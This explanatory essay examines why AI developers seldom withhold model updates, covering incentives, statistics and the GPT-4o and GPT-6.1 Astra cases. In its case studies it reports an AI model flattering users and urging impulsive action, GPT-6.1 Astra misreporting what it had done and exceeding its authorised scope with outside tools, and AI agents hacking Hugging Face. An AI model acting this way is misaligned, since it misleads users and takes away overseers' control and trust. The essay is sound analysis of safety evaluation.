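# Why organizations rarely choose not to ship a model update

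## What it means not to ship a model update

A model update is a new version of an AI model meant to replace or join one that people already use. Toward the end of each release cycle, the developer has an incumbent (the version in use now), a candidate (a trained version that staff have proposed for release), and usually a planned release date. Staff then decide whether to release the candidate. Leaving the incumbent in place and releasing nothing is a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that changes nothing.

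Release dates can be close together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release on September 28 because of safety results. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, thought OpenAI might have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. By October 7, OpenAI had updated Sol and Luna, according to its safety report on the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

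### What an update changes

Most chatbot updates keep the same base model and redo the training that comes after it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a GPT-4o update that went wrong, describes this process in unusual detail. Engineers take a base model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Changing a signal or its relative weight changes how the model behaves.

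OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the model's first year. For each one, teams tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it for launch. The release decision therefore covers all the adjustments at once, and adjustments that each helped alone can do harm together. OpenAI's early assessment was that this may have happened in the April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users.

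A regression is a way in which a candidate is worse than the incumbent. An update can contain several and still be a large improvement on average. In August 2026, two models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's incumbent for everyday chats. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on three sets of deliberately hard prompts, according to the system card (the safety report that comes with a model), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Sol scored 54.0 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of usefulness and safety in clinicians' work, up from the incumbent's 38.4. But Sol did worse than the incumbent on gore and disallowed sexual content, and it had a statistically significant regression in long simulated conversations about self-harm.

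OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no rise in bad self-harm responses when it tried the model with real users, it added a separate safeguard against graphic erotic content, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of self-harm test disagreed. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so their scores are a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. Someone still had to judge how much a worse self-harm score should count against better medical answers, because test results can't determine that.

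Calling a candidate model better than the incumbent always assumes some weighting of conversations, and often nobody has written that weighting down. Suppose a candidate is 1 point better in 98% of conversations and 20 points worse in the other 2%. The average change is 0.98 − 0.40, a gain of 0.58 points. If the 2% are conversations with people in crisis, and the developer decides that each point there should count three times, the sum becomes 0.98 − 1.20, a loss of 0.22 for the same model.

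A rule against shipping any update that shows a regression would not work, because tests are noisy. If a developer runs 40 independent tests, each with a one-in-twenty chance of showing a regression that isn't there, a candidate identical to the incumbent would fail at least one of them about 87% of the time. Developers therefore have to tolerate some bad results and decide which ones can stop a launch.

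### The review path in May 2025

A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops a release. For other tests, staff weigh the result along with everything else. In May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of check, only some of which were blocking.

OpenAI listed offline evaluations first. These are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, which the company used as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. In less formal expert spot checks, experienced staff talked to the candidate model to see whether it felt right, which they called a "vibe check". OpenAI described no score on either that would automatically stop a launch.

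Some safety evaluations could block a launch, but they covered a fairly narrow area, mostly direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone asking for help with a crime. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception, but it had used those more to track progress than to block launches. Models near the frontier of capability had extra tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A developer can satisfy such a rule by adding safeguards, so its natural effect is to delay a release.

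The last step was a small A/B test, which gives some randomly chosen users the candidate model and others the current model, then compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and patterns of use. It ran these tests only once it believed the candidate was potentially a good improvement. A/B tests are good at showing whether people like a model, but much weaker at detecting harms that users don't notice or, as with flattery, enjoy.

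Together, these rules did not cover a candidate that passed every blocking evaluation, scored well offline and pleased users in the A/B test, but seemed off to expert testers. Somebody had to argue for holding it despite the good results. OpenAI faced this situation with GPT-4o in April 2025, and launched. It has since revised its process, and published its current account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026.

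OpenAI described its safety evaluations as a check that the model "meets our safety bar", which is an absolute standard. An update can meet that standard and still be less safe than the model it replaces. Shipping it then leaves users worse off in that respect, even though the review worked as designed.

### Release, delay, restriction, rollback and no-op

News reports tend to conflate several things a developer can do with a candidate. The simplest is to release it, after which most users lose access to the incumbent. In a delay, the developer still intends to release the candidate later. In a restricted release, only some people get it. In a rollback, the developer withdraws a released update and returns to the earlier version. In a no-op, users never get the candidate.

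Within about a month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then gave it a restricted release. In August 2026 the company paused parts of its work on the model because of its hacking ability, but said that it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On September 3 it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cybersecurity functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to the way Anthropic had restricted its model Mythos. OpenAI's caution was real and slowed the release, but the company never decided that users would be better off without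 the model.

Rollback is the outcome people most easily mistake for not shipping, since both end with the old model in place, but in a rollback users have already had the bad version. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the full rollback alone took around 24 hours, and by then the update had been live for days. Rollback also isn't always possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone would be able to download. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

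GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a no-op. It was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, but *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The label is a little provisional. Gangwar pointed out that the cancellation didn't rule out a later launch, and if OpenAI does launch the same candidate, the decision will have been a delay. "No-op" is the right word because OpenAI dropped the planned release without setting another date and said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

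### Four ways a decision can turn out

If we ignore intermediate outcomes, the developer either releases the candidate or holds it. If we also assume that the candidate is either better or worse than the incumbent under some agreed weighting, there are four combinations.

| | Candidate is better | Candidate is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Users gain; usage and ratings may rise | Users complain, things go wrong, and the developer may roll back |
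| Hold | Users miss an improvement they never saw | Users escape a harm they never saw |

Only a bad release reliably produces evidence, and only if people notice the fault. Holding back a candidate looks the same from outside whether it was good or bad, because the incumbent stays in place. Nobody can identify the people who were spared harm or who missed out on a benefit. A good release is only slightly easier to see, because once the incumbent is gone, there is nothing running beside the new model to compare it with. Ratings may rise for some other reason, such as a new feature that arrived the same week.

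A developer that runs an A/B test and then decides not to ship has at least some evidence of how the candidate performs with real users. If it ships, it can keep a small group of users on the old model and continue the comparison. But if it rejects a candidate before A/B testing, users never try it, so whether the rejection was right remains a matter of opinion.

Developers can't be certain whether a candidate is better when they decide whether to release it, so it makes more sense to judge a hold by the evidence at the time than by what would have happened. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is better, *G* the benefit of releasing it if it is better, and *L* the harm if it is worse. Releasing has an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and holding counts as zero, so holding is justified when *p* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the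 developer should release at anything over 50% confidence. If the harm is four times as large, the threshold is 80%. A quick rollback shrinks *L* and so lowers the confidence needed, which is a good argument for releasing a doubtful update when the developer can detect the problem and reverse it. This argument fails for downloadable weights and is weak for harms that take months to show up.

A decision not to ship can be justified and still turn out to be wrong. If a developer requires 80% confidence that an update is better than the current model and has only 70%, it should not ship, even though by its own estimate the update is better in seven out of ten such cases.

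### What "rarely" can mean

In one sense, developers constantly decide not to release models. They train experimental versions, look at the results and discard most of them, and nobody outside the organization hears about it. A release cycle that produces a candidate but ends without a release seems to be unusual.

How often a developer declines to ship depends on whether we count versions, candidates or release cycles. Suppose a developer trains 200 versions in a year, puts 10 forward as candidates over six release cycles, and releases five updates. It has declined to release 97.5% of its versions and half of its candidates, but only one cycle in six, about 17%, has ended without a release. The company could truthfully claim to reject nearly everything it trains, even though critics would be right that it nearly always ships.

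No developer is known to publish the figures for its own case. OpenAI publishes a good deal about its models, but it ties publication to release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it committed to publishing its risk findings "with each frontier model release", and its online collection of system cards, *Deployment safety*, covers how deployed models perform. If OpenAI drops a candidate, there is no release for a report to accompany. The five GPT-4o updates therefore don't show whether OpenAI rejected no candidates that year or twenty.

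The decisions not to ship that become public are skewed toward major models. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. That model had a name, a planned release month and a good claim to be the company's best, none of which a minor update would have. Because OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be a subtle change, it did not proactively announce even the release. A decision to drop an update like that would probably leave no public trace.

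The Wall Street Journal's reporter called the cancellation "a rare case" of a major developer ditching a new release over safety concerns (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). That is a fair description of the public record, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside companies, where the true rate could be much higher. Even a low rate wouldn't prove bad judgment, because if developers mostly put forward candidates that are better than the incumbent, they should mostly release them. The worry is about cases where the evidence favours the incumbent and the developer releases the update anyway.

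### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Psychologists use the term action bias for a tendency to act when doing nothing would be at least as good. Overtreatment, the medical version, means treating a patient who would have done as well or better without it. De-implementation is an organised effort to reduce or stop a low-value practice, such as a scan that rarely changes what the doctor does next.

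A team with a finished candidate model and a launch date is in roughly the same position as a doctor with an available treatment and a patient who expects something. But medical researchers can observe what happens to patients who aren't treated, while the equivalent information is missing for AI models. Researchers can assign some people to treatment and others to waiting, follow both groups for years, and find out how often waiting was the better choice. Hospitals and insurers record how many patients had a procedure and how many didn't, so researchers can calculate how often it is done. Because the same decision comes up thousands of times, they can also test ways of getting doctors to do less. An AI developer makes its decision far less often, and each time for all of its users at once.

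## Theory: how incentives and selection favour release

Suppose a good release benefits users by *G* and a bad one harms them by *L*. A developer that cared only about its users would hold a candidate whenever *p*, the probability that the candidate is better than the incumbent, fell below *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The people who decide have other things at stake, and most of these favour release. Let *c* be the total value of these other stakes, which the deciders gain from any release, whether the update is good or bad. Release then looks worthwhile to them whenever *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* + *c* is above zero, so the confidence they need drops to (*L* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 1, *L* is 4 and *c* is 1, the required confidence falls from 80% to 60%. They release every candidate between these two levels, although users would on average do better without it.

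AI developers don't publish how they reward staff or what people say in launch meetings, so outsiders can't measure *c*. There are several reasons to think it is above zero.

### Credit for releases

If a team spends three months on an update and releases it, the team can take credit for a launch and usually for some metrics that improved. If it decides instead that the current model is better, it has only a memo to show for the work. Even if the memo is right, the team can't point to anyone it helped. A release therefore benefits the team and the managers whose targets it meets, even when the new model is worse for users.

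Promotion could strengthen the preference for release over time. If a company promotes people for launches, most of those who approve launches will have had several of their own. They can sincerely favour release, because they have seen many launches go reasonably well and have almost never had a way to see the benefits of holding one back.

Rewarding launches is reasonable because managers can see a launch, but would struggle to tell a team that wisely held its candidate from one that failed to build a good one. If holding earned the same bonus, both teams would receive it. Fear of blame for a bad launch discourages release, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly.

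### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money or effort that no later decision can recover. Suppose a developer has spent $50 million training a candidate. That money is gone whether or not the developer releases the candidate. If release would do $2 million of net good, the developer should go ahead, even though the candidate wasn't worth training, and should hold it only if release would do net harm. The mistake is to treat the $50 million as a reason for release, on the grounds that holding would waste it.

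Psychologists call a related mistake escalation of commitment: continuing or adding to a failing course of action because of an earlier decision to start it. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 University of Illinois students made financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose whether its consumer or industrial products division would get $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All the students then saw figures for the next five years, which showed either that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, or the reverse. Each student then split another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million.

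Students gave more new money to an earlier investment if they had chosen it themselves or if it had done badly, and they gave the most when both were true.

That last result hasn't held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the procedure with 400 people recruited online, having registered their plan in advance. These are the average amounts that went to the division chosen first:

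| | Participant had made the first choice | Someone else had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division had recovered | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Division had kept declining | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People again gave more to a division they had picked themselves. But they moved money away from failure, the opposite of what Staw found, and there was no sign that failure made personal responsibility matter more. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, didn't find even the responsibility effect. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants invested more in whichever division was doing better. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left out this step, which may matter. Teams that ask for a large training budget usually have to justify it in writing,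 so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

Evidence for sunk-cost effects in general is somewhat better. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020, *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of this came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more because they own them.

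The evidence supports a mild tendency to stick with an earlier choice, but not the idea that bad news makes people more committed to it. A candidate with poor results will probably lose support, but more slowly if the people who commissioned it also judge it. Those people avoid writing off their own project, which benefits them but harms users and the company. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* cautions, however, that almost no experiment has tested personal responsibility with real consequences.

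People can also give up too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past failures from persisting with a bad project affected later escalation differently from past failures from abandoning a good one. AI teams probably have mostly the first kind to learn from, because abandoning a good candidate leaves little evidence of the mistake.

### A short period at the frontier

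Delay also costs revenue. In June 2026 Dean W. Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that developers recoup a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use frontier models, but a week's delay costs the same when the developer chooses it.

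Falling prices make it plausible that delaying a release loses revenue. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If prices follow costs, work that would bring in $100 million this month would bring in about $81 million next month. This is a rough estimate, because developers don't cut prices at once and customers buy more when they do.

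Margins are too small to make this loss trivial. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from public reporting that OpenAI earned a gross margin of about 30% on GPT-5 after computing costs. That margin had to go toward all other expenses, including research. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, arguably a better model, a little over three months after GPT-5.

The developer and its investors gain from an early release. Users also gain if the model is good, but a bad model released in a hurry harms them. Ball's argument is much stronger for a new flagship than for a routine update, because a developer that holds back an update still earns money from the current model and loses only the extra revenue the update would have brought. For a small change in a chatbot's tone, that could be close to nothing.

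Developers also have commercial reasons to go slowly. Liberty (2026) reported in *Living One Model Ahead* that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux said it had raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by about six months. Thompson (2026) suggested in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading developers' calls for a slower pace may be sincere, but that extra time would also suit them strategically. These advantages depend on having a very strong model to keep in-house, so a candidate that is worse than the incumbent doesn't provide them.

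### The release-timing game

When a rival is about to release, a company that waits can lose market position as well as weeks of revenue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, includes an invented case of two firms about to launch similar systems. If both delay to finish their safety work, they split the market, which is acceptable to both. If only one delays, the firm that rushes gets its best outcome and the other gets its worst. Each firm therefore does better by rushing, because it wins most of the market if its rival delays and avoids the worst outcome if its rival rushes too.

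In Qi (2026), *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, firms choose when to release a model. The model gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it, though each month adds less than the one before. Later profits are worth less, and the firm that releases first gets more than half the market.

This example uses Qi's formulas with invented numbers. Quality after *t* months is 1 − e^(−0.5*t*), which is 39% after one month and 63% after two. Waiting reduces the value of profits by about 10% a month. The first firm to release gets 60% of the market, and firms that release together get half each. A perfect model released today would be worth 100.

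1. A firm with no rival would release after 3.6 months. Quality is then 83%, and further improvement is no longer worth the wait. The release is worth 58.
2. Two firms that both wait this long get 29 each.
3. If one of them releases a day earlier, it gets 60% of the market, worth 35, and the other gets 23.
4. The other firm can foresee this, so it plans to release a day before that. The first firm replies by moving its own date forward, and so on.
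5. The undercutting stops at about 1.1 months, when quality is only 44%. Going first is now worth just 23, which is no better than letting the rival go first and releasing a finished model at 3.6 months.

Early release hurts the firms as well as their users, since each firm gets 23 instead of the 29 it would have got if they had waited together. If the first mover takes 70% of the market instead of 60%, the early release comes after only 19 days. If it takes barely more than half, the pressure to hurry nearly disappears. That pressure therefore depends heavily on how easily customers switch, and they may switch between AI models more easily than Qi's argument needs.

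Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date. This looks too strong given the payoffs above, because two firms that released together at 1.1 months would get 19 each, and either could do better by waiting. But the main point holds even if only one firm releases early.

Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it would backfire, because firms would announce sooner and freeze a less finished model. This doesn't seem to follow either. The wait reduces the payoffs of going first and going second in the same proportion, so it should delay the release without changing the announcement date. Qi's argument for a minimum quality standard is sounder, since no firm gains by rushing out a model that can't pass.

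People in the industry do reason this way. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing.

In this game, though, every firm releases eventually, and more work always makes the model safer. The game helps explain why a firm might release a good model too early. It is less useful for explaining why a firm would release a candidate that nobody should release at all. It is still relevant there because dropping a candidate usually means waiting for the next one, and a firm that waits can lose ground to rivals.

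### Who feels the harm and who feels the delay

Even without a rival, Qi's firm would release too early, because harm to other people doesn't reduce its profits. If that harm is the square of the shortfall in quality and has a weight of 1 in Qi's formula for social welfare, the best release date in the example is 4.3 months, compared with the 3.6 months the firm would choose without a rival. Rivalry accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 4.3 months and 1.1, and the firm's disregard for harm to others accounts for the rest.

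Harm to people outside the organization is easy to neglect when it is spread thinly. Suppose an update wastes two minutes a week for each of 50 million users. Together they lose about 1.7 million hours a week, but hardly anyone will complain about two minutes. Delaying the update by a week burdens perhaps a few dozen people, who have told customers a date and reserved the computers. They know exactly how the delay would affect them, and they attend the meeting where the release is decided.

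Timing adds to the pressure to release. An organization feels the effects of a missed launch date immediately, but it may take months to see that a model makes people slightly too dependent on it. By then the previous model is gone and the team is working on something else.

In the formula, the company bears only part of *L*. If only a quarter of the harm reaches the company as complaints, lost customers or bad press in the earlier case where *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, then *L* is effectively 1, and the confidence needed falls from 80% to 50%. Credit for launching, with *c* equal to 1, lowers it to zero. The deciders would then prefer to release any candidate with even the slightest chance of being better. These numbers are invented, but in general two moderate distortions can together reduce the required confidence to zero.

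The company does bear some of the harm itself. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August 2026 that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company didn't pause some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Losing staff is expensive and quickly noticed. But researchers are more likely to resign over a dangerous frontier model than over an update that is slightly worse than the last one.

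### How an unbiased team can release too much

Even without these incentives, a team that wants only what is best for users can release too many updates if it takes its test results at face value.

Suppose that candidates' true benefits relative to the incumbent follow a normal distribution with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1, so the average candidate is slightly worse than the incumbent. This is reasonable for a model that has already been through many rounds of improvement. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about companies that test new "challengers" against a well-optimised "champion": most challengers won't be better. The test adds noise, also with standard deviation 1. Releasing any candidate also subtracts 0.3 from its benefit, because users have to relearn habits and fix whatever they had built around the old version.

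A candidate that scores *x* has an expected benefit of (*x* − 0.2)/2. This is halfway between its score and the average candidate's benefit of −0.2, because luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in scores. A candidate that scores 0.6 has an expected benefit of only 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 needed to justify a change. Release is justified only for scores above 0.8, which about 24% of candidates reach.

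A team that releases every candidate scoring above 0 releases 44% of its candidates, and about 46% of those releases have an expected benefit below the cost of change. Out of 100 candidates, this team makes 44 releases and gives users a net benefit of under 6 points. The team with the 0.8 rule makes 24 releases and gives users a net benefit of about 10 points. Together, the first team's 20 extra releases do more harm than good, even though each beat the incumbent in testing.

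The second team forgets that change has downsides and that high scores are partly luck. A team that corrects only the first mistake, by releasing only candidates that score above 0.3, still releases 36% of them, and a third of those releases are unjustified.

If a team picks candidates because they scored well, some will have been merely lucky, so the winners' scores overstate how good they are. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the example, candidates that score above 0 have an average score of 1.06 but an average true benefit of 0.43. After ten releases, the team would believe it had improved the product by more than 10 points, but the true improvement would be about 4, or little more than 1 after subtracting the cost of change.

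A company tends to overestimate the benefit of a launch when it uses the same A/B test to choose what to launch and to estimate the benefit, according to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). The bias grows with the noise in the test. It also accumulates across launches. Adding up only the statistically significant experiments inflates a company's estimate of its total progress, an effect examined by Lee and Shen (2018) and summarised in *MUSE* (2025). A team with an inflated record will naturally feel confident about its next release.

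Teams can still make good decisions despite the winner's curse. If a team has no prior reason to favour either of two versions and switching has no downside, it should pick the one with the higher score, even though that score is probably inflated. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected scores worked best for choosing between versions when there was a real difference to find. Picking the higher score goes wrong when switching has a downside or challengers tend to be worse, and both are often true when a candidate is meant to replace a mature incumbent. Berman and colleagues also warn against overcorrecting, because some corrections make the estimates so uncertain that managers may turn down changes that would have helped.

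Retesting adds to the problem. When a candidate fails, the team can adjust it and try again. If five variants are all worthless and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten variants it is 40%. This can happen without any dishonesty. The team has every reason to keep working after a failure and to stop after a pass, so it rechecks unlucky results but not lucky ones. A fresh test of the variant that passed would cut the 23% to about 1%, but it would take time just when the team finally has something to release.

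### The case for releasing often

The example above assumes that the average candidate is slightly worse than the incumbent. If the average candidate is 0.6 better, the score needed for release falls from 0.8 to 0, and the team that releases whenever the score is above 0 is following the right rule. If the average candidate is 1 better, the developer should release 84% of its candidates, including some that scored a little below the incumbent, because a slightly low score is then more likely to result from bad luck than from a worse model.

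AI has been improving so quickly that releasing an update may often be better than holding it back. GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer factual errors, so if OpenAI had held it for three months, people would have had three more months of avoidable errors. Reviewers who count only the harms of release will miss this harm from delay.

The case for releasing an update is much stronger if the developer can roll it back. Suppose a better candidate gives users 1 point a week until the next update ten weeks later, and a worse one costs them 1 point a week until the developer rolls it back. Each switch between versions also costs 1 point. If the developer rolls back a bad update after one week, a good release gains 9 points and a bad one loses 3. Releasing is then worthwhile whenever the developer is more than 25% confident that the candidate is better. It should therefore release some updates that it thinks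 will probably fail, because a bad update harms users for only a week, while a good one benefits them for ten.

No fixed set of test questions will show what millions of people do with a new ability, or which of their existing habits it breaks, so a developer can learn this only by releasing the update. Developers that release often also put fewer adjustments into each update. If something goes wrong after an update with four adjustments, the developer has four possible causes to check instead of the twenty it would have in a larger update. Holding a candidate can therefore make the next release riskier if the held adjustments are added to it.

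This argument is probably correct for many updates, but it depends on the developer noticing harm quickly. If a bad update takes eight weeks to detect instead of one, the confidence needed to justify release in the last example rises from 25% to 53%. Flattery is hard to detect quickly because it improves the usual measurements while making the model worse.

The argument also depends on candidates staying better on average, by enough to justify each change. As an incumbent matures, improvements get smaller, but customers still have to recheck their work after every update. A developer could therefore keep a policy of frequent release after it had stopped being right. The winner's curse makes this hard to notice, since the measured gains stay positive for longer than the real ones.

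Rollback must also undo the harm, and it may come too late if attackers have already used the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that helps both the attackers and the defenders of computer systems. The defenders' welfare depends on how far ahead of the attackers they are, so releasing the model to both at once may not help the defenders. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a lead, which the developer has to weigh against the delay for everyone else.

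Finally, somebody has to be willing to reverse the release. In the 1970s, Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* reported on groups who role-played the managers of a company selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 control groups was willing to withdraw the drug, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire about that decision called it irresponsible. Role play is limited evidence, and OpenAI did withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that fault was conspicuous and users complained loudly. With a less obvious fault, the people deciding on a rollback would have the same credit, spending and launch dates to protect as when they approved the release.

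## Release decisions at AI developers: what the documented cases show

Two of OpenAI's release decisions are unusually well documented. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before the model reached customers. In both cases, the new model was better than the existing one in some ways and worse in others, and some OpenAI staff had doubts about it. Most of what outsiders know about either decision comes from OpenAI.

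### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI wanted the GPT-4o update to give the model fresher data and make better use of user feedback and memory (the details ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

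OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do this in combination. Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, the honest answer scores higher overall, 9.0 to 6.6. Two changes each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user ratings. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 8.0 to 7.2. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.8 to 7.0, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

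Before launch, the offline evaluations looked fine, including those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for flattery.

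Staff then considered whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions, even though the evaluations and the A/B test had positive results. They decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. The full rollback started on Monday and took about a day, so some users had the update for around five days.

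OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It is harder to say whether the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, which depends on how much weight the A/B test and the testers' doubts each deserved.

The A/B test was very weak evidence of whether the update was good or merely flattering. Suppose staff began 80% confident that it was good. Users like flattery, so a flattering model might be just as likely as a good one to do well in the test. If so, a good result should have left staff as confident as before. Suppose also that experienced testers feel something is off with 20% of good updates and 60% of flattering ones. Their doubts would reduce confidence from 80% to 57%. If a bad release does as much harm as a good one does good, 57% is still enough to launch. If it does twice as much harm, the developer needs 67% and should hold the update.

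These figures are invented, and the most important is how often testers have doubts about an update that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI didn't publish. If testers complained about the tone of every candidate, their complaints would carry no information, and a team that always deferred to them would never ship. If they had approved the previous four updates without hesitation, their doubts about the fifth deserved a lot of weight. A company could measure this rate by recording testers' impressions before each launch and checking them a month later.

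The launch can also be reasonably defended, since OpenAI was watching the update closely, could withdraw it, and did so within days. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the model gave seriously bad advice to only one in 10,000 of them, 50,000 people would have received it. OpenAI said it hadn't fully appreciated how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a rollback can't undo what people have already done on that advice.

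### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra had to improve on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only a few weeks earlier, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best did what people intended. Part of the evidence was a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company designed the test in light of an incident earlier that summer, when its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

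OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff in an interview for the Wall Street Journal that it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization." It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain concluded that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

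The model's main improvement may have contributed to its faults. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). An agent that can't finish a task with the access it has can stop and say so, ask for more access, or look for another way. The more strongly training rewards finished tasks, the more likely the agent is to look for another way. Training that rewards reports of success can also teach a model to leave out what failed. This explanation is likely, but OpenAI has not published an analysis that confirms it.

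Press accounts give no scores for either regression, so outsiders can't tell how large they were. How a candidate looked also depended heavily on which model was the incumbent. A candidate that exceeded its scope in 10% of cases would look much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Small regressions from a perfect score are also hard to distinguish from chance. If the test had 100 cases, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and a new model would need around six failures before the difference was statistically significant.

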